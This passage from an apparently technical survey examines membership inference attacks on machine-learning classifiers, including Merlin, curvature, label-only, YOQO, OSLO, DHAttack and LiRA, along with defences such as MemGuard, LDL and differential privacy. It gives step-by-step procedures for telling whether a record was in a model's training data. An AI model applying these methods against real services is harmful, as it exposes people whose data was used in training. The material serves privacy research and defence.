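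The Merlin attack runs 100 trials on each record, each time adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate. The Merlin ratio is the share of trials in which the loss rises. The attacker classifies a record as a member if its ratio reaches a threshold chosen on the attacker's own model.

On the network trained on purchase records, the average ratio was 0.57 for members and 0.52 for non-members, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 in both groups. These averages are close, so the ratio is a weak sign of membership for a typical record and is useful only in the extreme upper tail. The precision of about 93% mentioned earlier came from a threshold of 0.88, which few records reach. When Jayaraman and colleagues aimed for an FPR of 1%, precision was 85% and the attack identified roughly 4% of members.

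Many members had a ratio of exactly zero because noise did not change their loss at all, and Merlin counts only increases. Some non-members also had a ratio of zero, because their loss was already so high that noise never raised it. Merlin therefore treats a flat loss around a record as evidence against membership, although other attacks treat it as a sign of membership.

Merlin also outperformed a loss threshold on other kinds of record. On news articles, its best precision was 98.8%, while the threshold's never exceeded 58%. On hospital records, Merlin reached 92% and the threshold 76%. Merlin had no clear advantage on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network there classified only 48% of its training images correctly, so most members had a high loss and were not near a minimum.

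Jayaraman and colleagues then combined the ratio with two limits on the loss, in an attack they call Morgan. It labels a record a member only if the ratio is high and the loss falls between the limits. The lower limit excludes non-members that are easy to predict. For the purchase records, the limits were 0.000034 and 0.0006, and precision rose to 98%. It was still 97.5% when non-members outnumbered members ten to one.

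However, at their most precise settings, these attacks caught only about 0.1% of each network's 10,000 training records, or around ten per run. One more false positive would lower the precision by several points. The results show that the attacks can expose a few records with high confidence, but they are weak evidence for ranking one attack above another by a few points of precision.

Carlini and colleagues tried Merlin on image networks that generalise much better than the ones Jayaraman and colleagues attacked. They queried each image 100 times and chose the noise size carefully. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack caught 0.0% of members on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.4%, the same as the plain loss threshold's. Because the data and models differ, these results do not refute the earlier finding on purchase records, but they do mean that counting how often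 noise raises the loss is not a dependable signal on well-trained image models.

Ali, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that the problem was how the attacker used the noisy copies. In their version, the attacker sends each noisy copy to shadow models that trained on the original example and to others that did not. For each copy, the attacker computes a likelihood ratio that measures how much better the target's answer fits one group than the other, then averages the ratios over the copies.

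At an FPR of 1%, adding the noisy copies in this way raised the TPR of four shadow-model attacks by an average of 2.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and by 0.25 points on handwritten digits. These gains are modest, and each test used only 200 images, about half of them non-members. An FPR of 1% therefore means about one non-member is wrongly labelled a member, and 2.5 points means two or three more members are caught. Still, the result fits Carlini and colleagues' finding about augmented copies. Extra queries seem to help when the attacker knows what answers to expect on that particular example.

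### Measuring the curvature of the loss

Merlin records only whether the loss goes up, but an attacker could also measure how sharply it bends. The input loss curvature is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each coordinate of the input. It is near zero where the loss is flat and large where the loss climbs steeply on all sides.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy (2024), in *Curvature Clues*, found that unseen images have higher curvature on average than training images. They suggest that training puts each training image in a flat region, while an unseen image lies slightly to one side of such a region. But curvature also depends on the image. A typical picture with many similar ones in the training set has low curvature, and an unusual one has high curvature even if the model trained on it. A single threshold for all images would therefore confuse unusual members with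 non-members, as a single threshold on the loss does.

Computing the curvature directly takes access to the model's parameters, so Ravikumar and colleagues estimate it from scores alone. The attacker draws two random vectors u and v, with every entry +1 or −1, picks a small step h, and sends four altered copies of the image x to the model. From the four losses they compute

D = ℓ(x + hv + hu) − ℓ(x − hv + hu) − ℓ(x + hv − hu) + ℓ(x − hv − hu).

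Up to a constant factor, the estimate is D × (u·v) / (4h²), where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the loss is linear near x, the four terms cancel and D is zero, so the estimate measures only curvature. Averaged over many random choices of u and v, it approaches the true sum of second derivatives. Ravikumar and colleagues average ten rounds with h = 0.001, which takes 40 queries per image.

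Because the step h is small, dividing by 4h² multiplies any error in the returned losses by 250,000, so the estimate would probably be ruined if the service rounded its confidences to a few decimal places.

Ravikumar and colleagues trained 64 shadow models for each CIFAR dataset and used 52 existing ones for ImageNet. For each image, they fitted one normal distribution to the curvatures from shadow models that had trained on it and another to the curvatures from those that had not, then compared the target model's curvature with both. They mainly compared their attack with LiRA, the shadow-model attack of Carlini and colleagues, which does the same with confidences. The curvature attack had an AUC of 0.775 on ImageNet, 0.935 on CIFAR-100 and 0.688 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.735, 0.889 and 0.617 for LiRA. On ImageNet, the older attack of Sablayrolles and colleagues, which sets a loss threshold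 for each example, reached 0.765, so curvature improved on the best alternative there by only about 0.01.

At an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-100, one variant of the curvature attack caught 23.9% of members, against 15.8% for LiRA. Its advantage was larger at an FPR of 0.01%, with 17.2% against 6.6%. Another variant had the best AUC but caught only 8.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. One of the two variants scores an image by the ratio of the two probabilities, and the other, as Ravikumar and colleagues write it, by minus the logarithm of that ratio. Taking a logarithm does not change how the images rank, so the two should perform identically at every threshold. The gap presumably comes from the implementation, for example from ratios too large for the computer to represent, and is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

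When the shadow models had a different architecture from the target, the curvature attack's advantage over LiRA depended on the target. With ResNet18 shadow models and a VGG11 target with batch normalisation, the curvature attack caught 22.8% of members at an FPR of 1%, and LiRA caught 3.2%. Against an Inception network, the figures were much closer, at 19.5% and 16.7%. Both attacks did poorly against a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. The curvature attack caught 1.9% of members and LiRA 1.4%, where guessing would catch 1%.

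Ravikumar and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why curvature should outperform confidence when the training set is large, but it doesn't explain the advantage. The theorem gives upper bounds on how far each score's distribution can shift when an ε-differentially private developer adds one example. The bound for confidence is ε, and the bound for curvature grows with the size of the training set. If both bounds were tight, curvature would eventually be the better score. But the curvature at an image is a function of the trained model, and any function of a differentially private output has the same guarantee, so the bound of ε applies to curvature too. The theorem's bound for curvature therefore can't be tight once it exceeds ε. The experiments do support a dependence on size. On random subsets of CIFAR-100, the variant with the best AUC overtook the other attacks once the training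 set had about 5,000 images.

The link is firmer in the other direction, from privacy to curvature. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024), from the same line of research, derives an upper limit on average curvature that falls as the privacy guarantee gets stronger. Training with strong differential privacy should therefore leave less curvature signal for an attacker to use.

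Curvature has not replaced confidence as the standard signal. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) still treats LiRA as the strongest known attack for both language models and classifiers. Curvature requires at least four times as many queries, and estimating it from scores loses information. On CIFAR-10, the same attack had an AUC of 0.742 when Ravikumar and colleagues computed curvature from the model's parameters, but 0.688 when they estimated it from scores.

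Other researchers choose the direction of the disturbance deliberately. An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to make the model err. *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues, 2022) uses such changes to estimate how much the model's output varies near an example. According to Ali and colleagues, this attack follows the loss along a path of growing adversarial changes and needs the target's gradients to find that path. *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (2025) builds an attack on the iterations of a search for adversarial examples. Ali and colleagues don't need the target's gradients because they compute the changes on shadow models, choosing for each example the change that best separates models that trained on it from models that did not. The attacker then needs only the target's scores on the altered example. At an FPR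 of 1%, their attack caught 6% of members on Fashion-MNIST, while a version of LiRA whose shadow models never train on the tested examples caught none, though this test again used only 200 images.

### Rebuilding scores from repeated queries

When a service returns only labels, an attacker can use altered copies to roughly estimate the missing scores. In *Sampling Attacks*, Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) send the model 100 noisy copies of an example and count how many receive each label. If 93 copies are labeled "cat", the attacker treats 0.93 as the model's confidence in "cat" and runs an ordinary confidence-score attack. For photographs, the noise is a small random change to every pixel. For records made of zeros and ones, the attacker flips each entry with a small probability, chosen by testing on a shadow model.

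A more confident input tends to keep its label on more of its noisy copies, so counting those copies is enough for an attack that only ranks examples. The count does not really reproduce the confidence, because it depends on the size of the noise as well as on the distance from the decision boundary.

The substitute worked best on records of the places people had visited, where it matched the AUC of 0.89 from an attack using the real scores. Each of these records has 446 entries, and the best setting flipped about seven of them. On purchase records, the substitute had an AUC of 0.67, against 0.69 with the real scores. The gap was larger on images, at 0.66 against 0.78 on CIFAR-100 and 0.55 against 0.59 on CIFAR-10. Ten copies per example were too few on every dataset, giving an AUC of 0.60 on CIFAR-100. Raising the number from 100 to 1,000 added at most 0.02 on any dataset.

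## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz used noisy copies to reconstruct the missing confidence score, then ran an ordinary score attack on it. An attacker can also use the labels directly, without reconstructing a score. Suppose a classifier that tells cats from dogs labels two photographs "cat", with a hidden confidence of 99% for the first and 55% for the second. One query of each photograph can't distinguish them. But if the attacker shifts both photographs by a pixel in several directions, the classifier will probably label some copies of the second one "dog", because a small drop in confidence is enough to change its label. The photograph that keeps its label on more copies probably had the higher confidence.

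Choquette-Choo and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack that used labels alone, the gap attack. They designed three that go beyond it. The first counts the model's correct answers on shifted or rotated copies of an example, the second counts them on copies with random noise added, and the third measures the example's distance from the decision boundary.

### Shifted and rotated copies, step by step

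The attack on shifted or rotated copies runs as follows.

1. The attacker trains a shadow model with the target's architecture, on other data from the same population.
2. The attacker chooses between rotations (three queries, counting the original) and shifts of d pixels in total (4d + 1 queries).
3. The attacker sends the copies of many examples to the shadow model and writes down, for each copy, a 0 if the label is right and a 1 if it is wrong. With d = 1, every example produces a list of five digits.
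4. The attacker trains a small classifier, with two layers of ten units each, to tell the lists of the shadow model's members from those of its non-members.
5. The attacker queries the target with the same kinds of copies of the suspect example and passes the resulting list to the classifier, which outputs "member" or "non-member".

A photograph that the target classifies correctly in every position gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. If the target misclassifies only one shifted copy, the list contains a single 1, and the example looks a little less like a member. The classifier in step 4 is optional, since Choquette-Choo and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from a simple threshold. Training more shadow models made no significant difference to accuracy.

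The set-up assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training procedure, has similar data, and knows the correct label of the suspect example.

### Random noise and distance to the boundary

The noise attack measures nearly the same thing as Rahimian and colleagues' attack, but doesn't convert the measurement into a confidence. The attacker computes the share of noisy versions of the example that the target classifies correctly, and calls the example a member if the share is above a threshold. The attacker uses the shadow model to choose the threshold and the amount of noise.

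The boundary-distance attack looks for the smallest change to an example that alters its predicted label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues use HopSkipJump, an existing algorithm that builds adversarial examples from labels alone. It starts from an input that the model labels differently from the example, so the label must change somewhere on the line between them. The algorithm repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends get different labels, which takes ten queries to locate a point on the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length. This point is rarely the nearest one on the boundary, so the algorithm tests many small random steps around it to learn which way the boundary runs, moves closer to the example and repeats. These random steps use most of the queries.

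The attacker calls the example a member if the final distance exceeds a threshold set on the shadow model. An example that the target misclassifies from the start gets a distance of zero. A combined attack measures the distance for shifted copies as well as the original and gives all the distances to a small neural network.

### How much the labels recover

The table gives balanced accuracy on target models that Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained without augmentation. The score attack has access to all the confidences the target returns for the original example. The tabular datasets are hospital stays (Texas), shopping records (Purchase), places people visited (Location) and census records (Adult).

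| Data | Gap attack | Score attack | Augmented copies | Noise | Boundary distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 84.6% | – | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.2% | 55.7% | 53.9% | – | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | – | 80.3% | – | – |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | – | 87.4% | – | – |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | – | 89.2% | – | – |
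| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | – | 58.7% | – | – |

On CIFAR-100, the score attack beats the gap attack by 4.6 points. Using only labels, the boundary-distance attack recovers almost all of that advantage, and the attack that uses a handful of augmented copies recovers 1.1 points of it. The noise attack comes within four points of the score attack on every tabular dataset. On the census records, though, the noise attack does no better than the gap attack, and the score attack does only slightly better.

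In three places, a label attack beats the score attack, although scores contain strictly more information than labels. This happens because the score attack queries only the original example, while the label attacks also query points around it. A fairer comparison for the combined attack would be a score attack that queries the same altered copies. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not run that comparison, but they expected the two attacks to perform about equally.

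These target models overfit badly. A gap attack with 83.5% accuracy means training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 67 points. Choquette-Choo and colleagues copied the small training sets of earlier work to show that attacks using only labels work wherever attacks using confidence scores do, and they left larger training sets to later research. Their results are good evidence for comparing the two kinds of attack, but weak evidence of how vulnerable a well-trained model is to either.

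### Useful ranges and the price in queries

Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on 2,500 images, attacks using rotated copies beat the gap attack when the angle was between 1 and 8 degrees, and attacks using shifted copies did so when the shift was 1 or 2 pixels. The best setting beat the gap attack by 3 to 4 points.

The attacks on noise and distance cost far more queries for each example:

- With fewer than 100 queries, the label-only attacks already beat the gap attack by 4 points.
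- With fewer than 300, the noise attack was the best of them.
- With about 2,500, boundary distance matched the best score attack. It also matched an idealised attack that computes the distance from the model's own parameters.
- With about 12,500, the combined attack beat everything else.

The noise results on tabular data in the table above took 10,000 queries per record, many more than the attacks on images needed.

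Choquette-Choo and colleagues quote a price of $0.10 per thousand queries, so testing one patient's scan with 2,500 queries would cost only $0.25. Testing 10,000 candidates would take 25 million queries and cost $2,500, and a provider could well notice the traffic. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that limiting queries would be much of a defence, because an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

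### Why copies help here but hardly help an attacker with scores

Yu, Zhang and colleagues used confidence scores to attack models trained without augmentation, and ten altered copies added at most 0.2 points over a single query. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also attacked models trained without augmentation, but used only predicted labels, and the copies clearly helped. The first query explains the difference, because a confidence score gives the attacker more information than a label.

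For a linear classifier, the confidence on an example determines its distance from the decision boundary, so an attacker who sees the confidence learns little more by querying altered copies. An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't tell from one query how far the example is from the boundary, but can estimate the distance by checking which altered copies keep the label.

On this account, the copies should stop helping once they have recovered the score, and the experiments mostly fit this. The accuracy of the boundary-distance attack levelled off near that of the score attack on CIFAR-100, but was 2.1 points higher on MNIST, perhaps because distance follows confidence only loosely in a deep network. When the developer trains with augmentation, the copies also provide evidence of membership beyond the score, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that the augmentation attack then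 outperforms the others.

### Confidence masking, and why it fails

To protect training data from attacks that use a model's confidences, a developer might alter those confidences. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this confidence masking. The best-known example is MemGuard, which Jia, Salem and colleagues published in 2019. Before returning an answer, MemGuard adds numbers to the model's confidences, chosen so that the result is still a valid set of probabilities, the most likely class stays the same, and a membership classifier that the defender has trained guesses wrongly.

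For instance, MemGuard might turn confidences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 into 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The predicted class stays the same, but the unusually high confidence that marked the example as a member is gone.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested an especially strong version of MemGuard, which can change the confidences in any way that preserves the predicted class. It lowered the score attack's accuracy to 50.0% on MNIST and on all four tabular datasets. The label-only attacks' accuracy did not change, because MemGuard keeps every label the same. On Purchase, the noise attack was still 87.4% accurate.

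The score attack's 50% accuracy is a warning sign, because anyone who receives confidences also receives the label and can use the gap attack, which reaches 67.1% on Purchase. The score attack did worse only because the attacker had tuned it on shadow models without MemGuard, so it relied on high confidences that the defence had removed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore propose checking whether a new defence drives a score attack well below the gap attack. If so, the defence has probably masked the signal without removing it.

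The same objection applies to rounding the confidences or returning only the few largest. Adversarial regularisation is a partial exception. The developer trains the target model against a membership classifier, so that the model learns to answer accurately without letting the classifier pick out members. This brought the score attack to within 3 points of chance. Label-only attacks still did significantly better, but they could no longer beat the gap attack by more than about 3 points, so the method did remove some of the signal. It also reduced test accuracy to between 45% and 20%, depending on the strength of the defence.

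Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, independently reached the same conclusion about MemGuard. On one CIFAR-10 model, MemGuard cut the AUC of a score attack from 0.87 to 0.52, while the AUC of their boundary-distance attack stayed at 0.87. On a set of face images, the score attack fell from 0.76 to 0.51 and the boundary-distance attack stayed at 0.86.

### Attacks without shadow data, and attacks on a stolen copy

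Li and Zhang's boundary attack needs less knowledge than the one above. Choquette-Choo and colleagues set their distance threshold on a shadow model, which requires data like the target's training data. Li and Zhang instead generate 100 images of random pixels, which are certainly not in the training set, and measure how much each must change before the target labels it differently. They use a percentile of these distances as the threshold. Any percentile from about the 30th to the 80th worked well on their four image datasets.

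They also found that a rough estimate of the distance is often enough. On their most overfitted models, 131 queries per image gave an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100, and the AUC stopped improving after about 2,500 queries.

Their other method, the transfer attack, never queries the target about the suspect example. The attacker collects images from the same population, has the target label them, and trains a shadow model on those labels. If the suspect example's loss on the shadow model is low, the attacker calls it a member. The attack surprisingly works even though the shadow model never trained on the suspect example. Presumably the target's labels reveal where its decision boundary runs, including where training pushed the boundary away from a member, and the shadow model learns part of that shape.

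The transfer attack had an AUC of 0.94 against the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack. On CIFAR-100 and the face images, it was only about as good as the gap attack. Li and Zhang attribute this to having fewer images to label.

*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) combines the two ideas for tabular data. The attacker starts from a small set of records, makes altered versions of them, and queries the target for the labels of those about which the current copy of the model is least certain. The attacker then retrains the copy on the new labels and repeats the process until the query budget runs out. All boundary distances are measured on the copy, which requires no further queries to the target, so the provider cannot observe this step. On the Purchase, Location and Texas data, copying the model took about as many queries as an ordinary label-only attack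 would need for 1% of the training records. The accuracy of attacks on the copy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of attacks on the target.

Oksuz and colleagues write the rule so that an example is a member if its distance from the boundary is below the threshold, which is the reverse of every other boundary attack and of the reasoning behind them. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but it appears in both the text and the formula. The saving depends on scale, and they note that the older attacks may remain preferable for someone who can make only a few queries.

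### Down to one query

An attacker who steals a copy of the model can use it to test many examples, so the attack needs fewer queries per example. Another way to save queries is to work out in advance which altered version of an example will reveal the most about whether it was in the training data, and send only that one.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) observe in *You Only Query Once* that adding an example to the training set slightly moves the decision boundary near it. Some inputs near the example therefore get its correct label only if the model trained on it. Wu and colleagues call the region containing these inputs the improvement area, and their attack, YOQO, looks for a point inside it.

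The attacker trains 16 shadow models on data that includes the suspect example and 16 on data that does not. The attacker then adjusts a copy of the example step by step until the first group gives it the correct label and the second group gives it the runner-up class. The attacker sends this one copy to the target model and, if the model returns the correct label, classifies the example as a member.

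On a CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 training images, YOQO's accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 81.4% for a boundary attack that used more than 20,000 queries per image and 67.9% for the gap attack. YOQO also beat the attack that queries shifted and rotated copies. On shopping records, YOQO reached 68.3% and the boundary attack 74.2%, possibly because records with few entries leave less room to adjust a query finely. Each figure comes from 500 test examples, averaged over five runs, so small differences mean little.

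The attack uses fewer queries but more computation, since the attacker must train new shadow models for every suspect example. A version that needs less computation uses only the models that never trained on the example and keeps the altered copy close to the original. Its accuracy was 79.2%.

With YOQO as Wu and colleagues designed it, the attacker also cannot reduce false positives by catching fewer members, because a single right-or-wrong answer has no threshold to tighten. The attack on shifted copies has a milder form of this problem. Its five answers can form only 32 different lists, and if many non-members produce the same list as the typical member, no rule based on those answers can tell them apart.

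### Few queries and few false accusations

In *OSLO* (2024), Peng, Maji, Roh and Houmansadr measured how reliable label-only attacks are when the attacker flags only the most suspicious examples as members. They attacked a ResNet18 image network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the highest precision each attack could reach while catching more than 1% of members. Half of the tested images were members, so guessing would give 50% precision.

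| Attack | Queries per example | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented copies | about 10 | 69.2% |
| Random noise | about 700 | 61.3% |
| Boundary distance (HopSkipJump) | about 6,000 | 64.5% |
| Boundary distance (QEBA, a similar search) | about 6,000 | 71.4% |
| Transfer attack | none, after labelling the shadow data | 60.9% |
| OSLO | 1 | 96.2% |

Ten queries on augmented copies did almost as well as the best attack with 6,000 queries. But with any of the older methods, at least a quarter of the images labelled as members were non-members. When the HopSkipJump attack labelled the 4.4% of images farthest from the boundary as members, 39% of them were non-members. These are again the easy non-members, and measuring their distance more precisely does not help because they really are far from the boundary.

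Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating, for each image, how much change it should withstand if the target had not trained on it. The attacker trains shadow models of several architectures on other data and divides them into two groups. The first group is used to choose the direction in which to alter the image. The attacker stops altering it when the second group's confidence in the correct class drops below a chosen level, so an easy image is changed more than a difficult one. The attacker then sends the altered image to the target once. If the target still classifies it correctly, the image has withstood more change than a non-member should, and the attacker calls it a member. Lowering the stopping level makes the test stricter.

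For a CIFAR-100 network, OSLO identified 18.9% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 2.7% for the best older label-only attack. At an FPR of 0.1%, the figures were 6.7% and 0.3%. These last results are rough because the test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% means one non-member wrongly flagged. The 96.2% precision on CIFAR-10 is also rough, since it comes from about 50 members correctly flagged and two non-members wrongly flagged.

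When Peng and colleagues gave every image the same amount of change, the attack correctly identified 20.1% of members but also labeled 13% of non-members as members. Its precision was about 61%, roughly the same as the older attacks. This supports their explanation that the gain comes from adjusting the test to each image. Sending several altered images per example did not help much.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, use 30 to 50 queries and a simpler kind of copy. In their DHAttack, the attacker blends the suspect image towards a plain white one in, for example, 30 equal steps and records the step at which the target model's predicted label changes. The attacker repeats this on 256 shadow models that did not train on the image, fits a normal distribution to the results, and checks how unusual the target's result is.

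Suppose a photograph keeps its label for 22 steps on the target model and for an average of 12 steps on the shadow models, with a standard deviation of 4. The target's result is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, higher than 99.4% of the fitted distribution, so the photograph is probably a member. A non-member that is easy to classify might last 25 steps on the target, but it would also last about 25 on the shadow models, so it would not stand out.

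Against a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 images, DHAttack caught 2.6% of members at an FPR of 0.1% with 50 queries. Five other label-only attacks, including YOQO and two boundary attacks, each caught less than 0.2%, and guessing would catch 0.1%. The improvement in AUC was much smaller. DHAttack reached 0.752, compared with 0.717 for YOQO, the best of the five. Li and colleagues did not compare DHAttack with OSLO, and the target models differ too much to rank the two attacks from the published figures.

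Ordinary augmentations can replace the white image. Li and colleagues kept the rest of the method but blurred the image more and more until the label changed. At an FPR of 0.1% on three networks, this caught between 0.9% and 3.3% of members, compared with 1.6% to 2.9% for moving towards white and 0.2% to 1.2% for increasing rotation. Blurring was worse on average than moving towards white, however, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.65 against 0.72 to 0.75.

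Besides the 30 to 50 queries for each example, the attacker first asks the target to label 20,000 images for training the shadow models, which is as many queries as testing 667 examples at 30 each. Using the images' true labels instead lowered the share of members caught from 1.56% to 1.38% on one network, so an attacker might well skip this step. Using one shadow model instead of 256 had a larger effect, lowering the share to 0.32%.

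DHAttack depends on overfitting as much as its predecessors do. The CIFAR-10 networks it attacked had gaps of 24 to 33 points between training and test accuracy. On two traffic-sign classifiers with gaps of 8 and 7 points, it identified 0.68% and 0.16% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with AUCs of 0.57 and 0.56. It still identified more members than the other attacks on both, but its result on the classifier with the 7-point gap was close to guessing.

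### Defences that reach the label

Masking the scores doesn't stop these attacks, so a defence has to change the labels or the training. LDL, which Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues proposed in 2022, changes the labels. For each query, it makes many copies of the input with random noise added, averages the model's outputs on them, and returns the most likely class. The label then stays constant within a small sphere around each input, which makes it hard for an attack to measure distances precisely. Wu and colleagues found that LDL often reduced the boundary attack to the level of the gap attack but hardly affected YOQO. In Li and colleagues' tests, it cut the share of members that DHAttack identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 1.56% to 0.54%, still more than three times the figure for the older attacks.

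Training methods that limit overfitting work better but reduce the model's accuracy. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and differentially private training consistently reduced leakage. With most other techniques, even the gap attack still reached 60% accuracy or more. If a developer takes a network already trained on other data and trains only a new last layer, no attack beats the gap attack, probably because a single linear layer has little capacity to memorise examples.

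Differential privacy can protect against known attacks much better than its formal guarantee implies. Li and colleagues trained a network with so little noise that ε was 1,523, a value at which the guarantee rules out nothing, yet DHAttack's AUC fell from 0.718 to 0.538. Test accuracy also fell, from 75.6% to 58.1%, but most of that loss came from clipping, which limits each example's influence on a training step. Clipping alone gave an accuracy of 57.5% and an AUC of 0.706. Lowering ε to 6 reduced the attack to chance, with an AUC of 0.502, but also reduced the network's accuracy to 37.7%.

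### Beyond images

Label-only attacks are less consistent on data other than images, such as shopping records, where a small shift has no obvious meaning. On the Purchase dataset, DHAttack identified only 0.34% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, and its AUC of 0.727 was slightly below the 0.738 of an older boundary attack. Li and colleagues attribute these results to how they measure distance. Each entry in these records is 0 or 1, so the steps between a record and a fixed reference point do not form a smooth path.

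Researchers have begun to extend label-only attacks to other models. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) introduces GLO-MIA, which it describes as the first label-only attack on graph classifiers, models that assign a class to a whole network of linked points. Pre-trained language models have been harder to attack. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports comparisons in which earlier label-only methods mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and attacks that see the model's scores usually did better.

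## Comparison with attacks that train shadow models

The best label-only attacks, OSLO and DHAttack, work mainly because they use shadow models to estimate how the target would respond to each image if it had not trained on it. An attacker who can see the target's scores can apply the same idea more directly, often with a single query of the original example.

Most augmentation attacks also train a shadow model, so they don't simply replace extra models with extra queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues use one to teach their classifier what a member's list of right and wrong answers looks like, and Jayaraman and colleagues choose the threshold for their Merlin attack using a model the attacker trains. Yu and colleagues didn't need one, but only because they already knew some of the target's members and non-members. Li and Zhang's attack needs neither a shadow model nor known members, because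 it sets its threshold using images made of random pixels.

More importantly, attacks use shadow models for different purposes. An attacker can use one shadow model to learn a single rule for all examples, or use many to estimate what answer to expect on a particular example and compare the target model's answer with that estimate. The second approach is called per-example calibration.

### From one rule to a test for each example

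Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced the shadow-model attack in 2017. As Carlini and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains each shadow model on a random subset of their own data and collects its outputs on examples inside and outside that subset. The attacker then trains a small neural network to tell the two kinds of output apart, given the correct class, and runs it on the target model's output. The network can learn that members of the class "aeroplane" usually get very high confidence, but it can't detect that one particular aeroplane gets very high confidence from every model.

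In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues gave each example its own threshold, halfway between its average loss on shadow models that trained on it and its average loss on those that did not. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, also takes into account how much an example's results vary from one shadow model to another.

1. The attacker trains N shadow models on random subsets of the data, arranged so that each candidate example is in exactly half of the subsets.
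2. The attacker queries all the shadow models on the candidate and rescales each confidence p in the correct class to φ = log(p/(1 − p)).
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values of φ from the models that trained on the candidate, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the rest, with μ_out and σ_out.
4. The attacker queries the target on the candidate, computes φ in the same way and takes the ratio

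Λ = (density of φ under the "in" distribution) / (density of φ under the "out" distribution).

5. The attacker calls the candidate a member if Λ is above a threshold.

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on that ratio catches at least as many members as any other test with the same false-positive rate. The ideal ratio would compare how likely training is to produce the whole target model with and without the candidate. Nobody can compute that, so LiRA instead compares the likelihood of one number, the model's confidence on the candidate, in the two cases.

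Step 2 rescales the confidences because they bunch up just below 1. Confidences of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but rescaling turns them into 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2, and Carlini and colleagues found that the rescaled values roughly follow a normal curve. LiRA uses this curve to estimate how often rare results occur, since 128 models that never trained on an example are too few to measure directly something that happens once in a thousand times. An earlier attack that counts shadow models instead of fitting a curve cannot reach a false-positive rate below 1/N, where N is the number of models it counts. However, at very low false-positive rates, LiRA depends on the curve being right far out in its tail, where there is little data to check it.

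Here is how LiRA treats an easy non-member, using invented numbers. Both standard deviations are 1 for both photographs.

| Photograph (invented) | Target's confidence | φ | μ_in | μ_out | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aeroplane, non-member | 0.9975 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Unusual picture, member | 0.97 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 79 |

The aeroplane has the lower loss, 0.0025 against 0.03, so a loss threshold would flag it as a training example first. LiRA gives it a ratio just below 1, because models not trained on the aeroplane do equally well on it. The unusual picture gets a lower confidence, but that confidence is three standard deviations above what a model not trained on the picture would normally give it. In the terms of Yu and colleagues' second theorem, LiRA uses shadow models to estimate how well a model does on each example without training on it, which their own attack treats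 as the same for every example.

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to see how much the loss differs between images. Some images have a low loss even on models that never trained on them, and some keep a fairly high loss even on models that did. These properties are separate, since an unusual image can be easy to memorise.

### The offline variant

The method above trains half of the shadow models on the candidate, so the attacker must know the candidates before training and train again if a new one arrives later. The offline variant trains shadow models only on data that excludes the candidates. It scores each candidate by the probability that a non-member would get a lower φ than the candidate got from the target model. This score is 50% for the invented aeroplane and 99.9% for the unusual picture.

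Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline attack is only slightly weaker than the online one. At an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, it identified 7.1% of members, against 8.4% for the online attack. Others have not reproduced this. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024) ran the published code with 127 shadow models and measured an AUC of 0.552 for the offline attack, 0.720 for the online one and 0.582 for a plain threshold on the loss. They add that two earlier papers, one co-written by Shokri, also found the offline attack weaker than Carlini and colleagues reported. The offline version of LiRA, which takes less compute, is therefore probably much weaker than originally claimed.

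### What calibration gained on CIFAR-10

Carlini and colleagues ran eight older attacks and LiRA under the same conditions, with 256 shadow models for the attacks that use them. The table shows five of the results. "Outliers only" is an attack by Yunhui Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about the 10% of images that are least like the others.

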